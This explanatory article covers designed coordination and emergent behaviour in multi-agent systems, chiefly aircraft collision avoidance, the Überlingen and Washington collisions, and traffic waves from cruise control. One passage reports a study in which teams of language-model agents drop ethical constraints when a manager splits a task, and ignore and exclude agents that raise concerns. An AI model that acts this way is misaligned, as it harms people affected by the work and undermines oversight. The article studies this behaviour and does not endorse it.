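# Designed coordination and emergent behaviour in safety-critical multi-agent AI

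## What designed coordination and emergent behaviour are

Designed coordination and emergent behaviour are two ways a group of machines can come to act together. In designed coordination, people decide in advance which machines send which messages, do which jobs and give way to others. Emergent behaviour is a pattern that nobody specified, which arises as each machine reacts to the others and to its surroundings. Both occur in safety-critical systems such as aircraft, cars, power grids and teams of language models with access to live computer systems. Mistakes in these systems can kill people or cut off services they depend on.

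### The basic terms

An agent is a program or machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts with some independence. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, count both a heating controller and a self-driving car as agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, reserve "AI agent" for systems that adapt their decisions rather than follow a set plan. The wider sense is more useful for questions of safety, because some of the most dependable groups of machines consist of agents that follow fixed rules.

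A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another, which makes the subject hard. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) compares an agent's position to a chess player's, because the agent controls its own actions but can only anticipate those of the other agents.

A coordination protocol is a set of rules, fixed in advance, that specifies which messages agents exchange, in what order, and what each agent must then do. For example, drivers follow a simple protocol when they agree that whoever comes from the right goes first. Sifakis complains that recent standards for connecting language-model agents provide communication channels but don't specify what the agents should tell one another or why. On this view, a shared message format alone is not a coordination protocol.

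Designed coordination is joint behaviour that follows from a protocol, plan or assignment of roles that someone specified. Emergent behaviour is a pattern of the whole group that arises from interaction and that nobody specified for any single agent. Self-organisation is a slightly narrower term for order that forms in a group through local interaction, without a plan from outside. A deadlock, for example, can be emergent, but few people would call it organised. Emergent behaviour can be wanted and even intended, as when an engineer gives every robot the same simple rule because it will make them form an orderly flock.

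A specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough to check behaviour against. Some requirements, such as "park the car", are complete once met. Others, such as "never collide", must hold at every moment, and these matter most in safety-critical systems.

### Who decides, and whether anyone specified the pattern

People often confuse two questions about a group. The first is whether a single centre decides for every agent (centralised control) or each agent decides for itself (decentralised control). The second is whether someone specified the pattern that the group forms (design) or no one did (emergence). All four combinations exist, so the type of control does not determine whether the pattern was designed.

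- Central and specified: a drone light show, in which every drone flies a path that a planner worked out beforehand.
- Decentralised and specified: two airliners on a collision course, whose onboard units settle on opposite manoeuvres under an agreed protocol.
- Decentralised and unspecified: a flock of starlings.
- Central and unspecified: a team of language models whose orchestrator (an agent that assigns tasks to the others and collects the results) splits up a job in such a way that the ethical limits on it drop out, though nobody asked for that.

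Even a perfect record of every member's position may not show whether a group's coordination was designed or emergent. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, imagine six objects moving round a circle at equal distances. The objects could be parts of a rigid merry-go-round, or they could be drifting in a current without reacting to one another. They could also be robots with a single crude sensor, each turning one way when it sees another robot ahead and the other way when it does not. Or each robot could be running a controller written to keep it circling a target, evenly spaced from its neighbours. Vega and Nowzari add that systems which look alike under controlled conditions can behave very differently when disturbed, so a recording of good group behaviour is weak evidence of how the group will respond to the next disturbance.

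The word "swarm" is ambiguous in the same way. It usually means a large group of agents that coordinate mainly by local interaction or by traces they leave for one another. Vega and Nowzari report that engineers tend to call the drone show a swarm and that biologists refuse to. They also discuss definitions that tie emergence to the observer's surprise. Under those definitions, a behaviour would stop being emergent as soon as someone understood it. Asking whether anyone specified the pattern avoids this problem, because the answer doesn't change when a researcher works out the mechanism.

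### When the group fails a check that every member passes

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn the idea into something one can test. Check the agents one at a time against a specification, then check them together. If the two answers differ, the property is emergent:

F(π) ≠ [F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)]

Here n is the number of agents, and π₁, π₂ and so on are their policies. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions from what it observes. π without a number is the joint policy, which is all n policies running together. F is the specification written as a yes-or-no check, true if the behaviour meets the specification and false otherwise. The sign ∧ means "and", so the right-hand side is true only if every agent passes on its own.

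The dangerous case is when the right-hand side of the formula is true and the left-hand side is false. The formula also covers the beneficial reverse, in which a group manages what no member could manage alone. Altmann and colleagues begin from a philosophical definition that makes emergent properties unpredictable, but the formula does not require unpredictability, so foreseeable failures also count.

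The result also depends on the choice of F. In one of their test worlds, two agents collect coins, and one trails the other without ever getting any. The pair passes if F requires only that they collect all the coins, but fails if F also forbids wasted trips. The trailing appeared in 15 of 20 random arrangements of the coins.

A rival definition of emergence is statistical. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) call a group's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome, meaning information available from the parts together but from none of them alone. For example, neither of two coin tosses alone reveals whether the two match. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which groups of ten language-model agents proposed whole numbers whose sum had to hit a hidden target, with only "too high"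 or "too low" as feedback. The groups showed synergy, but synergy alone did not predict success. It helped only where the agents were also aligned on the common goal. The measure can detect that a group acts as a whole, but a specification is needed to judge whether the group keeps within its safety limits.

Altmann and colleagues trace the failures to two approximations. Designers begin with a global specification of what the whole group should achieve. But an agent usually sees only part of the world, and designers can rarely work backwards from a joint goal to the right action for each agent. So they split the global specification into local ones, typically by giving each agent its own reward and its own limited view. This split can lose part of the global specification, so the agents may meet every local specification while the group fails the global one. Someone must then program or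 train an agent for each local specification, and the resulting agent meets it only "most of the time" or under certain conditions.

A rough fit between specification and finished product is common to all software and machine learning. Multi-agent systems also lose something when the global goal is split among agents, and Altmann and colleagues attribute emergent effects to this loss. In safety engineering terms, they call the inadequate specification the fault, the departure from the global goal the error, and the visible effect the failure. Such a failure can occur without any agent malfunctioning. In a footnote, they also acknowledge an earlier gap between what people want and what they manage to write down.

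### Two rooms and one doorway

The clearest example from Altmann and colleagues is a small grid with two rooms joined by a single doorway. One agent starts in each room and has its target in the other. An agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 50 for reaching its target, so it does best by taking the shortest path. The researchers trained the agents separately, giving each one its own position and its target's position but no information about the other agent. They then ran the two together, much as a factory might combine robots from different vendors.

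Each agent reaches its target when run alone, but when both run together, they arrive at the doorway at the same moment, because they start at the same distance from it, and neither can get past. They stay there until the program stops the run at 30 steps.

Altmann and colleagues solved the problem for the learning agents by adding a target that sends one of them on a short detour first. Two extra steps for the left-hand agent are enough to move the meeting point away from the doorway, and the pair then finishes in a mean of 13 steps. They also tried planning agents, which don't learn but compute a route over a map of costs. For these agents, they changed the costs of the squares so that the two routes differed in length, and the mean was 16.8 steps.

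This is a very small experiment on a single map. Only six of the ten training runs for the learning agents converged, meaning they settled on a workable policy. The researchers also knew where the agents would block each other before they devised the remedy. The example shows that a group can fail completely while every member follows its own specification exactly, and that changing one agent's incentives can remove the failure. It doesn't show how often real warehouse robots would get stuck. The repaired agents still have no rule about who goes first, so a designer who moved the doorway might have to start again.

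### Why safe agents need not form a safe group

Engineers use the word composition for inferring a group's properties from those of its individual agents. This works for weight, since a group's weight is the sum of its members' weights, but it often fails for safety. The smallest formal example needs only two agents. In *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026), one agent has capability u₁, another has capability u₂, and a single rule lets whoever has both obtain f, which is forbidden. Neither agent can obtain f alone, but together they can. For example, one program might be able to read confidential files but not send anything out, while another can send e-mail but has no access to the files.

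Spera acknowledges that security engineers have known for decades that harmless permissions can add up to a harmful one. Spera, who works at the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method, also examined 900 records of software agents using several tools and found that 42.6% contained steps that need two or more things at once. The structure is therefore common, but this figure doesn't measure how often the combination is dangerous.

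Teams of language models are a less clear-cut case. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 consulting and software tasks. They judged ethics in the consulting tasks against the constitution that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from a team gave the teams an ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents.

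Judging from the transcripts, this may have happened because a manager agent handed out narrow sub-tasks, and constraints it had not written into them tended to be lost. Altmann and colleagues describe the same loss when tasks are split, though here a program did the splitting. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but the others ignored their e-mails and then stopped including those agents.

The effect varies across models and tasks. With the later Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in two of the three settings (in consulting it shrank from 0.483 to 0.045) but stayed as large as before on a news-recommendation task. OpenAI's GPT models showed no consistent gap. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that no study of this kind establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Some of what looks like a failure of the group may therefore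 have been a weakness of its members. The cautious conclusion is that the group still needs to be tested even when each agent has passed its own tests.

Composition can fail even when the agents never influence one another. In a correlated failure, many agents fail in the same way at once because they share a model, a rule or an environment. Suppose three agents check the same decision and each misses a danger once in a thousand times. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in a billion times. If they run on the same model and fail on the same inputs, all three may miss it close to once in a thousand times, and testing each agent alone would not reveal the difference.

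### What the type of emergence implies for prediction

Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* gives the most widely used classification of emergent behaviour, which sorts it by feedback, meaning how the state of the group affects its members.

| Type | Mechanism | Example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, nominal | Fixed roles; the whole does not act back on the parts | A clock, an ordinary computer program | Predictable |
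| II, weak | The group's pattern acts back on its members | A flock of birds, a market bubble | Possible in principle, though not in every detail |
| III, multiple | Many feedback loops, some amplifying and some damping, often with learning | A stock market over time | Chaotic or not possible |
| IV, strong | A new kind of system appears, with laws of its own | Life, culture | Not possible even in principle |

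Darius and colleagues apply the scheme to AI agents. They leave strong emergence aside because they know of no multi-agent system that produces it. They consider unstable weak emergence, where feedback pushes in only one direction, the most likely source of large-scale harm. In their example, language models train on web pages full of other models' errors and so produce more errors for the next round of training.

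Fromm's last column should not discourage anyone too soon. Altmann and colleagues assign their own subject to type III, the unpredictable one, yet a pencil and the map of the two rooms are enough to foresee the deadlock. A better counterexample comes from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They took groups of language-model agents, 50 in the main runs, and repeatedly asked one agent at random which of two opinions it supported after showing it what all the others had chosen. Nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions mostly obeyed one equation:

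P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

P is the probability that the agent picks the first opinion. m is the current state of the group, from −1 (all for the second opinion) to 1 (all for the first). β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, h measures the model's own leaning, and tanh is a standard S-shaped curve. Physicists use the same equation for magnets. From β and h, De Marzo and colleagues calculated when a group can get stuck on the opinion the model leans against, and how many stubborn agents it takes to change the group's opinion. The experiments agreed well with both calculations.

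No agent's instructions contained the stuck state, so it is emergent by any of the definitions above, but it was still predictable. Prediction was easier because there were only two options, every agent saw all the others, and none had a memory. "Misaligned" here means only that a group ends up with an opinion that goes against its own default, which may be harmless.

### Three questions for every case

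Anyone who has to decide whether to trust agents with something dangerous faces the same three questions for agents in airliners as for agents on a cloud server.

A good prediction of the group's behaviour specifies in advance what the group will do, or will never do, and under which conditions, precisely enough that it could turn out wrong. The absence of failures so far is not such a prediction. The strongest predictions come from formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification in every case the model covers. The proof does not apply to anything the model leaves out. A measured law with a known threshold, such as the one for conforming language models, is weaker but still useful.

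A test of the group before use has to run the agents together, in the numbers and conditions they will meet, and compare their failures with what the application can tolerate. For safety-critical systems, Sifakis gives a figure of around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in a hundred million hours, which is more than 11,000 years of running a single system. Trial runs alone cannot establish such a rate, so engineers also rely on proofs, fault tolerance and strict limits on where a system may operate. For language-model agents, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulation and gradually increasing exposure to real consequences. They want evidence from several methods because scientists do not yet understand these models well enough to trust any single method.

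Failure attribution means tracing a failure to the agent, step, design decision or interaction that caused it, and to someone responsible. A good attribution identifies something that, if changed, would have prevented the failure, and supports this with records. Even then, there may be no single cause. In the two-room example, delaying either agent clears the doorway, so this test implicates both equally. The better candidate is the decision to combine two agents whose specifications took no account of each other. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes agents that draw on a shared reserve of energy. Each withdrawal meets a current need and the damage comes from their cumulative effect, so a complete and accurate log might not contain a single wrong step.

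Legal responsibility for a failure is a separate question from its cause. Engineers may know exactly how a group of agents failed while it remains unclear who is legally liable, and a court may hold an operator liable long before anyone has found the cause.

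## Aircraft collision avoidance: a protocol agreed in advance

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard device that warns pilots of an approaching collision. The more capable type, TCAS II, also instructs them to climb or descend. When two aircraft with TCAS II converge, their units follow a protocol designed in advance and exchange radio messages, without a central controller, so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

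Work on such devices began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Early designs could not ensure that two aircraft chose compatible manoeuvres, according to the booklet on TCAS II version 7.1 from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Doing so requires a reliable radio link between the aircraft. After another collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress made TCAS II compulsory. Since the end of 1993, airliners with more than 30 seats have had to carry it in US airspace.

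### How two aircraft settle who climbs

A TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. A transponder answers radar signals with an aircraft's identity and usually its altitude. The unit calculates the distance from the time the reply takes and uses its antenna to find the direction. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

The unit then estimates how much time is left, a quantity that engineers call tau:

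range tau = 3600 × distance ÷ closing speed

vertical tau = 60 × altitude difference ÷ vertical closing speed

Both results are in seconds when distance is in nautical miles, closing speed in knots, altitude in feet and vertical speed in feet per minute. The first approximates the time to the closest approach, and the second approximates the time until both aircraft are at the same altitude. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the unit issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") at 48 seconds, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to manoeuvre. Two airliners closing at 900 knots are 8.75 nautical miles apart at that point. Warning times are shorter at lower altitudes, falling to 25 and 15 seconds just above 1,000 feet.

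TCAS also uses fixed limits, because time alone would not be enough. An aircraft that approaches slowly from behind can come very close while the calculated time remains long, and two aircraft in level flight have no vertical closing speed. The limits are 1.1 nautical miles and 700 feet for a resolution advisory at cruising altitude.

To choose a direction, the unit projects two paths for its own aircraft, one climbing and one descending. It assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. It chooses the path with more vertical separation at the closest approach, unless that path crosses the other aircraft's altitude and the alternative gives enough separation (600 feet at cruising altitude). It then picks the mildest instruction that achieves enough separation.

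The unit then sends the other aircraft a message once a second, for as long as the advisory lasts, restricting which instructions the other aircraft's unit can select. If the first unit has selected a climb, the other unit can select only downward instructions, but it still determines how steep its own descent needs to be.

Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly before the other, so the first message decides which one climbs and which one descends. Occasionally both detect it at the same moment and may both choose to climb. Under a fixed tie-break rule, the aircraft with the higher transponder identification number (its Mode S address) then reverses its choice. The number is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to descend, but the two units only need to apply the same rule and reach the same answer.

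Since version 7.0, the units can also reverse their instructions once per encounter if the geometry changes. The aircraft with the lower number may reverse first, and the other then follows. This provision is relevant to the 2002 collision over southern Germany.

### Advice from a table of costs

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II and adjusted them by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, gets its advice from an optimisation described in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012). The paper models an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance. The state includes the altitude difference, both vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the instruction currently displayed. The random element covers what the other aircraft might do and how quickly the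 pilot responds.

The designers give a near-collision a very high cost, and give smaller costs to alarms and to changes of instruction. A computer then works backwards from the closest approach and finds the cheapest advice for every state:

J(s) = minₐ [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, C is the immediate cost of advice a, and P is the probability that this advice leads from s to a next state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The result is a large table, computed before takeoff, in which the unit looks up its advice during flight.

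No engineer chose the individual entries, so nobody can tell directly from the design how the system will behave. It still counts as designed coordination because engineers specified the costs, the model and the exchange between aircraft. The optimisation does not change that exchange. An ACAS X unit must still restrict the other aircraft's choice in a form that a TCAS II unit can use, since both systems will be in use for decades. Pilots also keep the familiar commands to climb and descend, according to the comparison of systems in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Washington collision.

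ACAS X also receives the GPS positions that other aircraft broadcast every second. The NTSB cites FAA studies in which the airliner version, ACAS Xa, improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65%. The reduction in alerts also matters for safety because pilots are more likely to trust a system that rarely alerts them unnecessarily. The standards for ACAS Xa date from 2018, but at the time of the NTSB's report no hardware was available for the type of regional jet that crashed in Washington.

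### What simulation and proof can establish

Near-collisions are too rare to test a system on, so engineers generate artificial ones. They fit a statistical model to radar recordings of how aircraft fly when they come close, draw a large number of encounters from it, and run each one with and without the system. The usual measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = near-collisions with the system ÷ near-collisions without it

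The FAA reports that developers ran millions of simulations to tune TCAS II. It also reports that safety studies estimate less than a tenth as many near-collisions with TCAS as without it, a risk ratio below 0.1. The near-collisions that remain include some that TCAS itself causes in encounters that would otherwise have ended harmlessly. Calculating a failure rate per hour from this ratio also requires knowing how often aircraft come into conflict, which depends on air traffic control.

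This is a strong prediction, but the FAA names three conditions for it. The other aircraft must report its altitude correctly, it must not manoeuvre in a way that defeats the advice, and the pilot must respond in the way the software was designed for.

Experience in service showed how much the last condition matters. Airlines first flew prototypes on scheduled flights. In the first trial, in 1982, Piedmont Airlines recorded about 900 hours with the displays hidden from the pilots. Later trials let crews act on the advice. Studies of radar data suggested that 90% of resolution advisories would require an altitude change of less than 300 feet. After the system entered general service, crews often changed altitude by much more than that and disrupted the controllers' traffic, which led to version 7.0.

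That version used the phrase "adjust vertical speed, adjust" when a crew needed to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots climbed or descended faster instead. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off". A simulation in which pilots always obey could not have revealed this fault, because the message between the aircraft was correct and the pilots misunderstood the spoken instruction.

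Formal verification does not rely on sampling, as simulation does. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) applied it to ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. A hybrid system models both continuous motion and discrete events, such as a new instruction. They placed a flat cylinder around the other aircraft to mark the near-collision zone. For each instruction, they worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys it will stay outside the cylinder, and checked the proof with theorem-proving software.

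Comparing these safe regions with the advice from a development version of ACAS X revealed counterexamples, situations in which a pilot could follow the advice and still enter the cylinder. Not every counterexample is a defect, because the system can correct its advice a few seconds later. An optimiser that minimises expected cost will also allow a small risk in some states to reduce alarms. But the comparison gave the developers specific situations to examine, which a risk ratio cannot provide.

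The proof assumes that the other aircraft keeps to a straight path and that the pilot accelerates at least as hard as the instruction requires. It therefore covers the advice given to one aircraft, but not the coordination between two aircraft that respond to each other.

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, needs a very large table because it also advises turns, and researchers have compressed this table into neural networks that use far less memory. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 networks from a prototype. They proved that some requirements held for every input in a given range and found inputs that broke others. These networks have since become a common benchmark for verification tools. However, a proof about a single output does not establish that a sequence of outputs will keep two drones apart.

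### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft from Bergamo to Brussels were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Lake Constance. Both carried TCAS II. They collided near the German town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders, TCAS data, radar and radio recordings (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

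| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev starts down. In the same second, TCAS instructs its crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing pilot switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
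| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The directions followed the rules above. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so sending it down kept the two aircraft from crossing altitudes. The controller, who did not know this, had chosen the Tupolev to descend. He also told its crew that the traffic was to their right, when the Boeing was on their left.

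In the Tupolev's cockpit, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, and the rate of descent stopped increasing. Then the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed forward again.

The BFU names two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, and the Tupolev crew followed his instructions and kept descending against the TCAS instruction. The underlying causes it names are contradictory international rules on TCAS and the management of the Swiss air traffic company, which had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the second rested.

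Conditions that night made the controller's error much more likely. He was working at two screens on two radio frequencies, partly to handle a late arrival at another airport. Technicians had switched the radar system to a reduced mode, and he did not know that this disabled the visual conflict warning, which would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The main telephone lines were off for the same work. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens and tried eleven times to call him.

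### Did the protocol work?

A common reading of the accident is that the protocol worked and everything around it failed, and there is good evidence for this. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter from three sets of data and found that both units had behaved as designed and that their first instructions would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them.

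Yet the BFU also concludes that the controller's late instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing stayed level. The controller's centralised scheme and TCAS's decentralised one would each have kept the aircraft apart on its own, but together they sent both aircraft down. Nobody specified the joint descent, and it meets Altmann and colleagues' test for emergent behaviour if one treats the two schemes as the parts to check.

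TCAS could also reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite of what it was told, but only under several conditions. One was that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers had set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. In this encounter the conditions were never met, so no reversal occurred. Instructions to climb or descend faster are also not coordinated between aircraft, and when the Boeing crew obeyed theirs, they brought the two aircraft closer together in altitude.

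Engineers had developed a change to the reversal rules before the accident. When Eurocontrol reran the encounter with this change, TCAS produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing crew had followed it. The FAA notes that pilots also flew against their TCAS instructions in a near-collision over Japan in 2001. The weakness was therefore foreseeable, and it lay in the software as well as the control room.

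The larger gap was in the rules for people, which differed between the two crews. TCAS can only coordinate two aircraft if both crews treat its instructions as binding. The Boeing's operator trained its crews to do so, using a clear FAA circular. The Tupolev's operations manual described correctly following the controller's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, and international procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. There was a clear warning against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS instruction, but it was in an annex that consists mainly of technical specifications.

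The exchange of messages met its specification, but the specification assumed that pilots would obey TCAS and that the controller would not intervene. Neither assumption was reliable in 2002, and the controller received no automatic message about what TCAS had advised.

The case is close to a best case for failure attribution, because fixed rules and synchronised recordings let investigators replay the encounter, change one element and see whether the aircraft still collide. However, nobody had recorded the background sound in the control room or the picture on the controller's fallback display, and the BFU recommended that future recordings include both. Replaying the encounter also shows that any of several changes would have prevented the accident, but it gives no way to rank them by blame. German law in any case limits such investigations to preventing future accidents and leaves liability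 to others.

Three months after the collision, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller says. Slides by the NTSB (2026) on the Washington accident confirm that US guidance now requires crews to respond at once, even against air traffic control instructions. The software changed later. Version 7.1, whose standard dates from June 2008, detects when two aircraft keep climbing or descending together because one crew has disobeyed its advisory, and it can then reverse the advice. A presentation by the FAA gives the international deadline for installing it as January 2014 for new aircraft and January 2017 for existing ones, more than fourteen years after Überlingen.

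### Washington, 29 January 2025

TCAS II is also designed to issue no resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when an airliner is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. On descent, the spoken traffic warning stops below 400 feet, though the text remains on the display.

The NTSB attributes the main limit to the technology of the time. Aircraft waiting on the ground to depart used to set off resolution advisories in landing aircraft. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so collision avoidance systems could filter out these false alarms, but nobody lowered the limits.

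On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet about to land at Washington's Reagan airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the jet's TCAS functioned as designed and gave no resolution advisory because of the altitude limits. It could still give a traffic advisory at that height, but the NTSB points out that the airline's rules, taken from FAA guidance, prohibited crews from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone. The crew could only try to see the helicopter at night against the city lights.

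The two aircraft could not use the protocol for choosing opposite directions because the helicopter carried no integrated traffic alerting system. Even without the altitude limit, the jet's unit would have had to select a manoeuvre without coordination, and the helicopter crew's actions could have defeated it.

Other defences failed in the same minutes. The helicopter was flying above the published altitude of its route, and its crew believed they had the jet in sight. A blocked radio transmission kept them from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the jet. The two aircraft were on different frequencies, so the jet's crew could not hear the helicopter's replies, and the controller never warned them about the helicopter. The tower's conflict alert activated about 26 seconds before the collision.

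The NTSB's probable cause, as AVweb summarises it, was that the authorities had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path without procedures to keep the traffic apart, and that several organisations had failed to deal with known risks. The NTSB's own summary, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), faults both the FAA and the Army for their oversight and risk management. It seems right to attribute the accident to these failures, because TCAS is a last resort and routine traffic at Reagan airport was passing through the one layer of air in which it is switched off.

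Investigators told the board that ACAS Xa and the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, could have reduced the risk considerably. The NTSB lists a cut-off of only 100 or 200 feet for ACAS Xr, but the standards are still in draft and the final figure is undecided. ADS-B In equipment, which displays the broadcast positions of other aircraft, already exists, but the FAA does not require it. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB*, a September news report for AVweb, that the board had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, including the one on requiring ADS-B In. Two months later, the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* warned that some of the hazards around the airport remained.

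## Cars and robotaxis: traffic waves and fleet-wide stoppages

Cars on a road have nothing like TCAS. Each driver or cruise control system adjusts speed to the car in front, usually without exchanging messages. Traffic can jam this way even when everyone drives sensibly. Fleets of driverless taxis have caused another kind of jam, in which many cars running the same software stop at once.

### A jam without an obstacle

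In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama of Nagoya University and colleagues showed that a traffic jam can form without an accident, roadworks or a bottleneck. They put 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h, according to *An accident?* (2008), the Institute of Physics' announcement of the study. Traffic flowed freely at first, but small variations in speed built up until some cars briefly stopped. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) gives more detailed data from a similar circuit, where the jam appeared after roughly ten minutes of even driving.

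On Sugiyama's track, each car had about ten and a half metres of road, including its own length. When one driver slowed a little, the driver behind noticed late and had to brake slightly harder, and so did the next. The slow patch travelled backwards as the cars drove through it. On a highway, the driver who set off such a wave would be far ahead by the time anyone had to stop.

Whether a jam forms depends on the number of cars per kilometre. Below a critical density, the gaps between cars absorb small variations, but above it the variations grow. Sugiyama's group suggested that engineers could estimate a road's critical density and keep traffic below it, for example by limiting how many cars enter a toll road. The jam was emergent, because the drivers had been told to keep moving at a constant speed, but the conditions that produced it were predictable.

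### How a disturbance grows from car to car

Engineers call a row of cars string stable if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from each car to the one behind. They measure this with the gain of each follower:

gain = size of the follower's speed oscillation ÷ size of the oscillation of the car ahead

Any disturbance is a mixture of slow and fast oscillations, and a car may respond to them differently. The gain must be at most 1 at every frequency, because oscillations at any frequency where it exceeds 1 grow from car to car down the row.

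A gain even slightly above 1 compounds quickly. If the first car slows by 1 m/s and every follower has a gain of 1.1 for that kind of disturbance, the tenth follower slows by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 m/s, and the twentieth by about 6.7 m/s. With a gain of 0.9, the dip would shrink to 0.35 m/s by the tenth follower. The growth is limited because a car can't slow any further once it has stopped.

String stability is unusual among group properties because engineers can check it one car at a time. If every follower has a gain of at most 1, the whole row is string stable. Engineers have to check the gain itself, though, because a car with a gain of 1.1 can still keep a safe distance and give its passengers a comfortable ride.

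### Cruise control on the road

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car automatically to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. Each car followed a lead car that changed speed on a schedule, over more than 1,200 miles in all. The manufacturers' software was closed to the researchers, so they fitted a model to the recorded behaviour:

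acceleration = k₁(s − η − Tv) + k₂(u − v)

Here s is the gap, η the gap at a standstill, v the car's own speed, u the speed of the car ahead and T the target time gap. k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects its gap, and k₂ sets how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. The full model also includes a sensor delay of up to about a second.

If one leaves out the delay, the algebra gives a simple condition for string stability:

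k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

Gunter and colleagues fitted a model to each car at its shortest and longest following-distance settings. The left-hand side of the string-stability condition is below 0.9 for all fourteen fits, and a sensor delay makes the condition harder to meet. They included the delay in their own analysis and found that every car was string unstable at both settings.

They then tested the prediction on the road with seven identical cars following a lead car at 50 mph, using the shortest following distance. When the lead car slowed to 44 mph, each follower braked harder than the one before. The last car slowed by 25 mph, an average gain of about 1.23 per car. That took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, so the system switched off and handed control back to the driver.

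The calculation predicted the direction of the effect correctly but underestimated its size. In simulation, the last car slowed only to about 33 mph and its cruise control stayed on. Only a test with the whole row of cars showed that the system would hand control to a human in the middle of a braking wave.

No single car was at fault, because each one only slightly amplified the disturbance it received from the car ahead. The cause was the controller's design, which all seven following cars shared. On a public road with many makes of car, the cause could not be traced to a single shared design.

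Gunter and colleagues point out that the systems may still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do, so these results don't establish that cruise control makes traffic worse. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) had earlier studied a single luxury electric car in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, and found that a moderately long row could damp some disturbances even though it was string unstable. The cars tested are also old by now, and manufacturers may have changed their settings.

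### Damping waves with messages and without them

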